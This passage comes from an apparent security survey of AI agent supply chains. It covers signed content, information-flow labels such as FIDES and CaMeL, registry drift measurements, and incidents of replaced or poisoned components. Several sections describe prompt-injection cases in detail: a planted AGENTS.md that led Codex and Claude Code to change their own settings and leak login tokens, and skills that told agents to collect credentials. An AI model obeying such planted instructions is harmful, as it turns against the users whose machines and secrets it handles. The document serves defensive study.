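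Companies can do the same with their own manuals and policies. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that approves a supplier under a risk policy the company replaced long ago, because the search index held both versions. The ContextNest system serves only documents that a responsible person has published. It keeps a chain of digests for each document's versions, takes checkpoints of the whole collection, and records which version the agent read.

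In a test of 30 questions with outdated document versions mixed in, agents using ContextNest gave acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 90–93% for ordinary keyword search. The difference is only one or two questions, so the test shows little about accuracy. In a more informative test, Sulpovar and colleagues repeated 50 searches of 1,060 documents. A common kind of index that searches by meaning returned different sets of documents for 80% of the searches, while ContextNest's own selection rules and keyword search returned the same documents every time. An operator who wants to reproduce what an agent read therefore has to pin both the documents and the search method, or save the results.

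Freezing content can also preserve an attack. Many datasets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a snapshot keeps any vandalism that was on a page when the copying program reached it, even if editors undo it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could predict that moment to within about half an hour for most articles. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits accordingly could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, ignoring obstacles such as blocked accounts. They recommended holding each snapshot for a while, similar to the waiting periods for new packages, and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Even a short delay would help, because by their figures editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

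These methods don't suit an agent that needs current information, such as hotel prices or details of a flaw announced this morning. For those tasks, the operator can save each page as the agent reads it, which helps a later investigation but doesn't prevent an attack.

### Signed content credentials

A signature could identify a page's author even if the operator has never seen the page. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for this. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software collects statements about a file's origin, called assertions, and wraps them in a claim, which it signs for the author. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

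C2PA was originally designed for pictures and video, but version 2.4 of the standard also covers text. The documentation of *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three ways to embed a manifest: in an HTML tag in a web page, in a comment or header in a structured file, or as a string of invisible characters in plain text. The documentation of *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* shows that the comment method works for Markdown, so a skill's SKILL.md could include a manifest.

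The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but the other methods may not. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the standard nevertheless reserves them for cases where nothing else is feasible. In January 2026, the Unicode Consortium objected in *embedded metadata in plain text* that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for these characters. Rashidi advises that clients should reject or reveal invisible characters in tool definitions, but a client that applied the same rule to retrieved text would reject some honestly signed documents.

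Suppose an agent retrieves a foreign ministry's travel advice that carries a valid credential. The signature ties the text to the ministry's key. If the manifest includes a trusted time-stamp, the time-stamp also provides what C2PA calls "proof of existence" at that time. An attacker could still serve last year's signed advice, as in a rollback attack on software, so the agent also has to check the date.

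The credential does not show that the advice is correct. *Beyond the Document* (2026) states that a signature authenticates the signed statement, "not the correctness of all underlying facts". The ministry might also have signed a page that includes a public comment containing an injected instruction.

Even a truthful, careful author usually has no authority over the agent. A newspaper may be a good source for news about a company, but no article in it should cause the agent to pay that company's invoice. C2PA describes its assertions as signals that help a person judge whether to trust a file. An agent would need rules for which authors may supply facts, which, if any, may give instructions, and how to treat unsigned pages. As long as most of the web is unsigned, an agent that needs the web has to accept unsigned text, so an attacker can leave the credential out. Nobody seems to have published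 a test of whether credentials make agents safer.

### Labels that limit what text can trigger

Information-flow control lets an agent read untrusted text while restricting what that text can cause. The software around the model labels each piece of data and checks the labels before every tool call, without trying to recognise malicious text.

One label records whether the data is trusted. Anything the model produces from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

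Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that uses these labels to enforce two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text has influenced it. It may send information only to people allowed to read it. The first rule alone would stop an ordinary agent from taking any consequential action after it read a single email from outside. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work.

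1. The planning model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the emails request a meeting. The second model can answer only yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer. If it is yes, the planning model asks the second model to put the date, time and participants into another variable.
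4. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A malicious email could still produce a false answer or a wrong date, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward the user's mail. The answer comes from untrusted text, so the operator has to decide whether this small influence is acceptable.

CaMeL, a related design, has the model write its plan in a restricted form of Python. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES can read a variable in full, but this marks everything it does afterwards as untrusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python, such as error handling, make it hard to guarantee where information flows. Newer systems try to track influence more finely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026),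 a survey, describes one that follows influence through the model itself and another that checks whether untrusted sources affected the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, compared with 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off and 20 against an agent that only removed unnecessary tools at the start of each task. With the rules on, no injection succeeded against any of the agents.

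The zero shows only that the rules work when the labels are right. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, but an operator has to choose labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

The rules also had a high cost. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
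|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the failures were the model's mistakes in handling variables, which should become rarer as models improve. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the rules forbid.

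Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES, because an unprotected agent in real use would keep stopping to ask a person for approval. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but takes the rules into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo. The count assumes that people approve the right things, and a single endorsement of a malicious email would let the agent follow every instruction in it.

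Labels don't prevent every attack. Text in an email can still make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, because writing a summary involves no forbidden action. The designs also assume that the tools are trustworthy, and Aun and colleagues describe a tool that defeats the labels because its reply contains hidden data from an earlier call.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

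Some of the text an agent retrieves is meant to give it instructions. Many coding agents look for a file named AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and follow it as the project's instructions. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and, since September 2026, has also read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that used an AGENTS.md file. The file was in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes, and contained instructions for a coding agent to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever Security's software stopped the installation. Nobody knew how the file got there, but Forever Security showed that a website could have put it there, because a web page can save a file with any name and contents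 to that folder without a click. Operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them, but they don't treat a text file as a program.

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that when the researchers ran the attack themselves, it succeeded against OpenAI's Codex in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts replaced the malware with a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in a folder it doesn't trust, but it trusts Downloads if the user has worked there before. The planted AGENTS.md first made Codex change its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run in every later session. The file was long (13 kilobytes) and dull, which seems to have helped, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

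Claude Code was harder to attack, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. Their CLAUDE.md contained an instruction to make a small settings change, supposedly for a company's internal gateway, that would send the user's requests and login token to an attacker's server. Claude Code followed the instruction about half the time.

Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, so it benefits if people take the danger seriously, and all these figures are its own. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but the share may differ among other companies. The tests are good evidence that the attack can work, but the single case on a customer's machine doesn't show how common the attack is or that a website was the source.

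Source labels would not have stopped this attack if the agent's software treated AGENTS.md as trusted. FIDES, for example, assumes that the agent's own configuration is safe. Google Cloud says scanners that look for known patterns also often miss malicious instruction files, because the files are valid text. It offers an AI system that analyzes their meaning instead.

OpenAI and Anthropic could change how their agents treat instruction files, although Forever Security argues that they have nothing to patch because the agents behave as designed. An instruction file can be pinned like a skill because, unlike a web page, it is on the user's disk before the agent starts and doesn't need to change daily. The agent's software could ignore any new or altered instruction file until the user approves it. Codex currently applies trust to the whole folder, so that trust extends to any file added later.

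An approval prompt would have drawn attention to a file that nobody remembered creating. It would help a developer less if she downloaded a whole project on purpose, because she would expect it to contain an AGENTS.md and might approve 13 kilobytes of engineering notes without reading them.

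## Registry measurements of how often components change

The more often components change, the harder it is for a user to keep up with the approval prompts from her pins. In 2026 two researchers measured how often entries in the official MCP registry change, and a third team repeated the same requests to working tools for eleven weeks. Their figures range from 3.3% to 51.1%, mostly because the researchers counted different kinds of changes in different groups of servers.

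### Changes in registry entries

*Same Name, Different Server*, a census by Obada Kraishan, covers the whole registry as of August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan compared the server's description, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote endpoints between each version and the next.

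| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 with several versions | Share of all 21,643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Remote endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

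Kraishan reports that 40.6% of the servers with several versions changed silently, which means that their identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of these servers had rewritten theirs. Each change also came with a new version record, so anyone who compared the records could see it.

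The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more for security. A client that looks up one of them by its registry name will send its requests to a different machine, and the protocol does not notify the user. Kraishan acknowledges that most of these providers had probably just changed hosting companies, but a takeover would look the same in the registry.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census can't show how often the text that a model reads has changed. It also didn't compare the code inside packages. The other 4,353 servers with several versions kept all three fields the same, but their new versions presumably often contained new code.

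### Half of the servers, or a fifth

The 51.1% figure excludes the 12,743 servers with only one version, since they had no earlier version to compare against. Counting them as unchanged lowers the share to 21%. The 21% figure is more relevant to a server picked at random from the registry, while the share among servers with regular releases is probably closer to 51.1%.

The figure for moved hosts, by contrast, understates how often hosts change, because it includes servers that have no remote endpoint. Only 35.9% of the version records list one. If the 8,900 servers list endpoints at about that rate, more than a tenth of those with an endpoint changed its host.

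Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared saved copies of the registry instead of reading its version history. A program checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy if anything had changed, producing 120 copies over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Bharti computed a digest of each server's whole entry and another of its description, which the registry limits to 100 characters. For a given starting date, Bharti counted the servers then in the registry whose digest differed at any point in the following weeks.

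| Time since the starting date | Entries with any change | Entries with a changed description |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for whole entries is fairly reliable, because three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures come from nine starting dates close together in the spring, when the registry was much smaller.

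Bharti's 19.1% is close to the 21% from the census partly by coincidence, because Bharti counted changes to any field over 89 days, while Kraishan counted changes to three fields over as much as eleven months. In both studies, most registry entries had not changed. In Bharti's data, about three quarters of servers never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

Entries also rarely disappear for good. Of the 19,099 servers Bharti saw, only 133 were missing at the end. Another 764 names disappeared and came back at least once, nearly always with identical content, so the most likely cause is a fault in the copying or in the registry. The servers behind the entries may be much less durable. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit of 414 internet-facing MCP servers, in which 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

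### Turning a daily rate into a monthly one

On a typical day, 1.465% of the entries in Bharti's data changed. Someone who wants a monthly figure might compound this rate, as a bank compounds interest:

share changed after 30 days = 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

The measured share was 11.9%, so the calculated share is about three times too high. The calculation assumes that each day's changes fall on servers at random, regardless of earlier changes. At this rate, a registry of 1,000 servers would have about 15 changes a day, or 440 in a month. If these fell at random, they would reach about 358 different servers, but Bharti's direct measurement implies about 119, mainly because the same servers change repeatedly. Over the full 89 days, Bharti counted 15,805 changes from only 4,652 servers.

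New servers add to the error because they raise the daily rate but were not in the group Bharti followed from the start. Servers had 38 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week in the registry and 6.9 in their tenth. Part of that drop comes from comparing different servers. Among servers Bharti could follow for all ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9.

In the first version of the paper, Bharti used the 3.3% monthly share of changed servers to estimate that about 20 descriptions a day would need a fresh check across the registry. A direct count gave 38.7. The estimate was too low because the monthly share leaves out servers that arrived during the month and counts a server once however often it changes. An operator can use the share to tell how much of an old audit still describes the current text, but needs the number of changes to plan how much people will have to read.

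### Different answers at the same version

The ProbeID study by Chen and colleagues tested whether tools kept giving the same answers, which registry data can't show. They recorded the exact versions of the 16 servers, sent each of the 59 tools a set of valid requests three times to measure how much its answers normally varied, and then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. They counted a tool as changed if its answers differed by more than their usual variation, so any difference counted for a tool that had always given identical answers.

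The seven tools whose answers changed at the same version did so for quite different reasons.

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools on one server | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | The weather |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | The recommendations, gradually | Probably the online service it queries |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A library that the version pin did not cover |

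The weather tools were working properly, since forecasts should change over eleven weeks. The AWS tool is harder to judge. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers), its distance from the original answers was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days. Two other tools on the same server didn't change. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the documentation service but did not find out what had happened there.

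The last three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. These servers use a software development kit that accepts a wide range of versions of an input-checking library, and npm chose again from that range during the reinstallation. Afterwards, the tools' error messages for invalid requests were worded differently. A full lockfile would have prevented this change. The researchers had not recorded which version of the library was originally installed.

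Chen and colleagues left three more tools out of the count. Two belonged to a test program that never returned a proper response. The third lists the folders that a file server may open. It began listing two folders instead of one after somebody renamed a folder on the researchers' computer and left a link in its place. A check on the server's answers would have raised an alarm even though the server had not changed.

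Answers from seven of the 59 tools (11.9%) changed over eleven weeks. The match with Bharti's 30-day figure is a coincidence, since that figure is the share of registry entries that changed in a month. The seven tools belong to four of the 16 servers. The researchers chose servers with reputable publishers and many downloads, and tested only tools that read data and need no login. Eighteen of the 59 tools returned an error for every request, so a change in their normal answers would have gone unnoticed. The study is good evidence that a version pin doesn't keep a tool's answers from changing, but the sample is too small and too selective to show how often they change across the registry.

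### What drift does not prove

Chen and colleagues found no changes that suggest an attack, but the methods used in the registry studies can't distinguish a malicious change from a harmless one. Kraishan did find that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in an automated scan of their source code. Most serious findings concerned servers open to the network without a login, which is usually due to carelessness. Kraishan's explanation, that hasty developers both rewrite entries often and leave security gaps, seems more likely than the changes causing the gaps or the reverse. Code size could also account for part of the link, because larger programs had more findings and the comparison does not adjust for size.

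The same scan looked for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions meant to manipulate the model. It used four patterns to search for text such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide something from the user or read a password file. It found no cases on 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates that, at 95% confidence, at most 0.027% of servers contain poisoning that the patterns can detect.

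That limit is probably too low. The patterns search only tool descriptions, and the scanner extracted descriptions from just 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. The patterns also can't detect disguised instructions, including those in invisible Unicode characters. The sample contained no real cases, so Kraishan couldn't measure how many the patterns would miss. The result still suggests that the crude poisoning researchers often demonstrate is rare in the registry's public source code. It is weak evidence about remote servers, which may run something other than their published code.

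Studies of skills have found far more malicious components. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. People often submit a file because they already suspect something, but VirusTotal also automatically scans every skill published on ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Submitted skills are therefore a poor basis for estimating what share of all skills is malicious, although they are a good place to look for new methods of attack.

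The measured share of malicious skills depends heavily on the sample. By February, VirusTotal (2026) had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills and flagged hundreds. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from several marketplaces, or 1.9%. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that the security company ESET examined about 900,000 skills and called more than 3,000 of them malicious, or about 0.3%.

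The methods also differ. VirusTotal uses a language model to read the whole skill, including its scripts, and summarise what it does, so it can flag an instruction even if it matches no fixed pattern. This may partly explain why hundreds of malicious skills were found but no poisoned tools. Another possible reason is that a skill can contain a script that installs malware directly.

These counts also differ from the registry studies in what they measure. A skill that was malicious when it was published has not drifted, and a pin would preserve it. To measure rug pulls, researchers would need to compare versions of the same skill and find those that turned malicious later. ClawHub has all its active skills rescanned daily, so the data for such a study may already exist.

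### How many new approvals a strict pin would demand

Suppose an operator uses 100 servers from the registry and her client asks for approval whenever a pinned item changes. The estimates in the first two rows below use Bharti's rates, and the last uses the 441 moves to another host in Kraishan's census.

| What the client pins | Approvals per month at the registry's average rate | Approvals per month for servers in their tenth week |
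|---|---|---|
| The whole registry entry | 44 | 21 |
| The description | 6 | 2 |
| The remote host | Fewer than 1 | Not measured |

Kraishan recommends pinning the host, which means the client remembers each server's host and asks the user again when it changes. The census figures give little reason not to, because they imply few prompts. Most entries were only a few months old, so the census may understate how often hosts change, but even at three times its rate the user would see about one prompt every two months.

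A strict pin would cover the tool definitions, but nobody seems to have measured how often those change across a registry. For local servers, the rate is probably between those in the first two rows, because a developer can reword half the tools without changing the 100-character summary, and many new releases change no definitions. The rate for remote servers could fall outside this range, because a provider can change its definitions without updating the registry.

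There may be more definitions to read than prompts. Kraishan's scanner found an average of 16 tools in each repository where it found any, so an operator with 200 tools might have 12 servers. She would see about five changed entries a month. If each change rewrote every definition on the server, she would have to read about 90 definitions a month, or three a day. That is much closer to the two a day she could probably keep up with than to the 30 a day that would wear her out.

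She can reduce the number of prompts further by avoiding the servers that change most often. If her 100 servers resemble the registry as a whole, dropping the five that change most would cut the 44 prompts to about 17. A server's history gives some idea of how often it will change. Among servers present throughout Bharti's study, 31% of those that changed in the first half changed again in the second, compared with 4% of the rest. This only helps with older servers, since new ones have no history.

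It would be a mistake to check only the servers that have changed before. Bharti tested this policy by rechecking 5% of servers, and it found only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. About half of all description changes were on servers too new to rank. Comparing digests takes so little work that a client can check every server instead of guessing which ones will change.

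Pinning a tool's answers would be even stricter, but it would not work for many tools. Sixteen of the 59 tools that Chen and colleagues tested gave different answers to identical requests on the first day, before anything had time to drift. An exact pin on those tools would raise alarms constantly, and the user would soon switch it off.

Comparing digests saves more work for a company that reviews the whole registry. Rereading all 19,000 descriptions once a week would mean reading about 2,700 a day, compared with about 39 a day if the company reread only those whose digest had changed. Bharti still recommends an occasional full review to catch new servers and anything the comparison has missed.

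Bharti also runs a scanner that evaluates registry descriptions, and used the data to check the scanner's results. Of 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 applied to text that the registry no longer published. Providers had rewritten 368 of those descriptions after the scanner evaluated them. The other 379 verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had used an old copy of the registry. It now rejects any copy more than 24 hours old.

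## Incidents in which an approved component was replaced

Registry records can show that a component changed, but rarely whether anyone meant harm. Reports of attacks and staged tests usually explain who made the change and which check missed it. One well-documented case shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. Several of the companies behind these reports also sell protection for agents, so they have a reason to publish alarming cases and large counts.

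A pin helps only if the client compares it with what it is about to run and refuses anything different. This check would have stopped some of the attacks below, but others did not change the pinned files.

### No effective pin

The code editor Cursor, which has a built-in agent, asked users to approve each new MCP server but tied the approval only to the server's name. A shared project can include a configuration file that lists local MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Somebody with write access to the project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then change the command. Cursor ran the new command whenever those colleagues opened the project, without asking again. The security company Check Point discovered the flaw and called it MCPoison.

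A digest of the whole entry would have stopped this attack. Cursor's July 2025 fix has the same effect, since any edit to an entry now brings back the approval prompt. The flaw is CVE-2025-54136 in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Check Point staged the attack, so the case is good evidence that the approval was faulty but doesn't show whether there were real victims.

The command can also stay the same while the program it starts changes. An npm package named postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a mail-delivery company that had not published the package. Fifteen versions worked as described, but in September 2025 the developer released version 1.0.16, which added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. Koi Security, which found the line, reported that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week.

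An operator who had pinned version 1.0.15 by digest would have kept the unaltered program until she accepted the update. Pinning the tool's definition would not have detected the change, because the new line was in the code that sends the mail. A signature would not have helped either, because the same developer published both versions. Anyone who first installed the package after the update had no earlier version to compare it with, and their best chance was to notice that the publisher wasn't Postmark.

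A larger case followed on skills.sh, a skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes findings by the security firm Zenity Labs in August 2026. Attackers copied existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until they had many downloads. They then added instructions for the agent to gather passwords, cloud credentials and login keys and send them to the attackers. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages reserving names, apparently for later attacks.

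A checked pin would have protected people who installed one of these skills while it was harmless, but it would have locked people who installed the skill later to the malicious version.

Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installations for one family of skills but could not say how many people the attack had affected. A company whose build system reinstalls a skill every night adds about 30 installations a month, and the total presumably includes downloads from before the skills became malicious.

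Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users still have to delete their own copies. A client that pins skills therefore also needs a way to check for withdrawn versions, because an approved copy will still match its digest after the skill is found to be malicious.

### A pinned skill with an unpinned link

In June 2026 AIR, a company that sells screening for agents' add-ons, tested what happens when a skill's files stay the same but a page they link to changes. AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build a web page for a brand using Stitch, Google's design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace's GitHub repository, which held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, and that it was in the marketplace a few days later. AIR also advertised it on Instagram.

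*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no malicious line in the skill's main file. The instructions tell the agent to check the Stitch documentation, treat it as the ground truth, install Stitch's software kit if it is missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same for a new product. The deception was in the documentation's address, which used a domain that contained Stitch's name but belonged to AIR.

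After the scanners approved the skill, AIR changed the page behind the link. The new page made agents collect the user's email address, and AIR went no further. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's count of roughly 26,000 agents reached, some of them on corporate accounts. Hoppe could confirm the submission, its review and the file from GitHub's public records, but the count comes only from AIR. The file was still online in late September.

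Pinning the skill would not have stopped this, because the skill's files never changed. Pinning the documentation page would have blocked the altered version, but also every legitimate update. It would be better for reviewers to require installation instructions to be inside the skill's folder, where the skill's pin covers them.

Information-flow control also suits this case better than a pin. An agent such as FIDES would refuse to run an installation command that an untrusted page had influenced, although it would also refuse when the documentation was harmless.

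AIR's figures suggest that many skills could fail this way. According to SiliconANGLE, the company found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. That is close to the 17,822 skills in the survey that Li and colleagues cite, so the two figures may come from the same data. Most of the links presumably lead to ordinary documentation. The count covers add-ons that depend on a page somebody else could change, far more than anyone has attacked.

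### Scanners that review a skill once

The scanners that passed AIR's skill included products from Cisco and NVIDIA. They were unlikely to flag it because the harmful text was not in the skill and did not yet exist when they scanned it.

Rescanning skills every day, as the OpenClaw marketplace does, would catch a skill whose own files turn malicious, including those that Zenity found. It would not catch brand-landingpage unless the scanner also opened the link. Even then, a website can show a scanner a different page from the one it shows an agent.

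*Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a finding by Manifold Security about placeholder domains, the invented addresses that authors put in examples. Some of these addresses are real, and their owners were redirecting visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw them, and Manifold observed them on Apple computers. The people who wrote the 349 skills had probably only made up an address without checking who owned it.

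Scanners also give different results for skills that haven't changed. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a study in which the share of skills that failed a scan ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%, depending on the scanner. If a skill passes a single scan, that result may therefore depend mainly on which scanner the operator chose. With a pin, she can at least check whether the skill she installs is the one that was scanned, provided the scanner publishes the digest of the files it read.

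### A name whose owner changed

Some marketplaces don't store skills and list only a GitHub repository address for each one, which includes the owner's username. CraftedSignal explains that when an owner changes usernames, the old one becomes available to anyone. An attacker can claim it, create a repository with the same name as the original, and supply the files for every later download. The study found 121 skills that depended on seven such repositories, and the most popular of these skills had more than 2,000 downloads.

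Image datasets had the same weakness when the domains they listed expired.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports much higher figures from the company's own research, which it calls SkillJacking. AIR says 925 skills already in use could be hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. *Partnering with Air*, by Sequoia Capital, one of AIR's investors, describes the same research differently, saying the 925 skills were fetching software and prompts from dead links, which AIR then registered.

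The difference affects whether a pin would have helped. If the repository that held the skill had a new owner, a checked commit pin would have stopped the attack with an installation error, because the new owner could not supply different files under the old commit's identifier. If the skill stayed where it was and a link inside it had gone dead, a pin on the skill would not have helped, just as with brand-landingpage. The operator would have needed a separate pin for each linked file.

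Both accounts may be accurate for different skills among the 925. AIR's total is hard to compare with the 121 in the other study, because that study counted only repositories that an attacker could claim through an abandoned username. Neither number measures how often criminals have used the method. AIR also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it released its own skill scanner on the day it published SkillJacking, according to Sequoia.

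### A compromised publisher

An attacker who breaks into a publisher's account can tamper with its packages without needing a lookalike name or an abandoned repository. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises a case that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a software company's session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious Python package. The package stole the company's GitHub credentials and source code. The attacker then released a self-copying program that spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories and poisoned a package the company published.

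Customers who had pinned an earlier version of that package by digest would have been safe until they accepted the new release, but those whose software accepts anything from a trusted publisher would have been exposed, as in the TanStack attack.

Restoring the old pin may not undo the damage after someone accepts a bad release. Trent notes that malware from the same family has added commands to Claude Code's settings that run at the start of each session. Uninstalling the package does not remove these commands, so the user has to check the agent's settings as well as its components.

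The TrojanPony campaign included a smaller number of compromised publishers. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) reports AIR's count of 487 public GitHub repositories that contained the campaign's code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives a breakdown as of 26 November in *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026).

| Kind of repository | Number | Would a checked pin have helped? |
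|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies of the malicious skills | 413 | No, if the first version installed was already malicious |
| Repositories linked to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 | No, for the same reason |
| Honest developers' repositories that attackers had broken into | 20 | Yes, for users pinned to a commit from before the break-in |
| Fake AI desktop programs | 3 | No |

The attackers imitated popular skills and advertised their copies as improved versions. The copies did what the originals did, so users had little reason to suspect them. The malware arrived with a genuine updater from Notepad++, a text editor. The updater had a valid signature, but it loaded a malicious file that the attackers had placed beside it, and the signature did not cover that file.

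One of the copied skills was still listed on skills.sh on 26 November, with passes from three scanners. Most of the 487 repositories are copies of other repositories, so the total overstates the number of separate attacks. It also does not measure how many people installed anything.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

Pinning a plugin to a reviewed commit should stop many of the attacks above. In September 2026 AIR announced a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how four widely used coding agents enforced such pins. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but did not confirm that they had received it.

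A catalogue entry for a pinned plugin contains the address of a Git repository and a commit identifier, a 40-character hash of the commit's contents.

A Git branch is a name that points to a commit, and the repository's owner can make it point to a different commit at any time. A program can request a version from Git by commit identifier or by branch name. A branch can have almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit identifier. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that if a string could refer to either, Git chooses the branch.

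The example below uses made-up identifiers, shortened to four characters.

| Step | Identifier |
|---|---|
| The marketplace reviews a commit and pins it | 7c1e |
| The agent asks Git for that commit | 7c1e |
| Git finds a branch named 7c1e, which points to another commit | e95a |
| The agent installs the files from the branch | e95a |
| The agent reports which commit it has installed | 7c1e |

The agent's report repeats what the agent requested. To find out what it received, the agent has to get the identifier of the commit now on disk from Git and compare it with the pin. In this example, e95a does not match 7c1e, so the agent should stop before running anything. Constantin describes the fix as a single line.

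Gemini CLI downloaded the correct commit but then referred to it by a temporary name that Git assigns to recent downloads. If a branch had the same name, Git again chose the branch. The same comparison would have caught the error, because it checks the files that arrived, regardless of the name used to request them.

npm's lockfile check avoids this problem because it examines the downloaded file itself. The four coding agents treated the pin as a request and assumed that Git would fulfil it. Of the four assumptions behind a pin, the one that failed was that the bytes that run are the bytes somebody checked.

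#### Who was exposed

An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository to exploit the flaw. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the plugin's author turns malicious, somebody steals a maintainer's account, or the repository passes to a new owner. The attack doesn't require a dishonest marketplace. The flaw is more serious because users rely on the pin to protect them in these three situations.

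Trent reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin after it is installed, without the user clicking anything. Red Hat adds that a plugin's command can call a script that contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the original installation.

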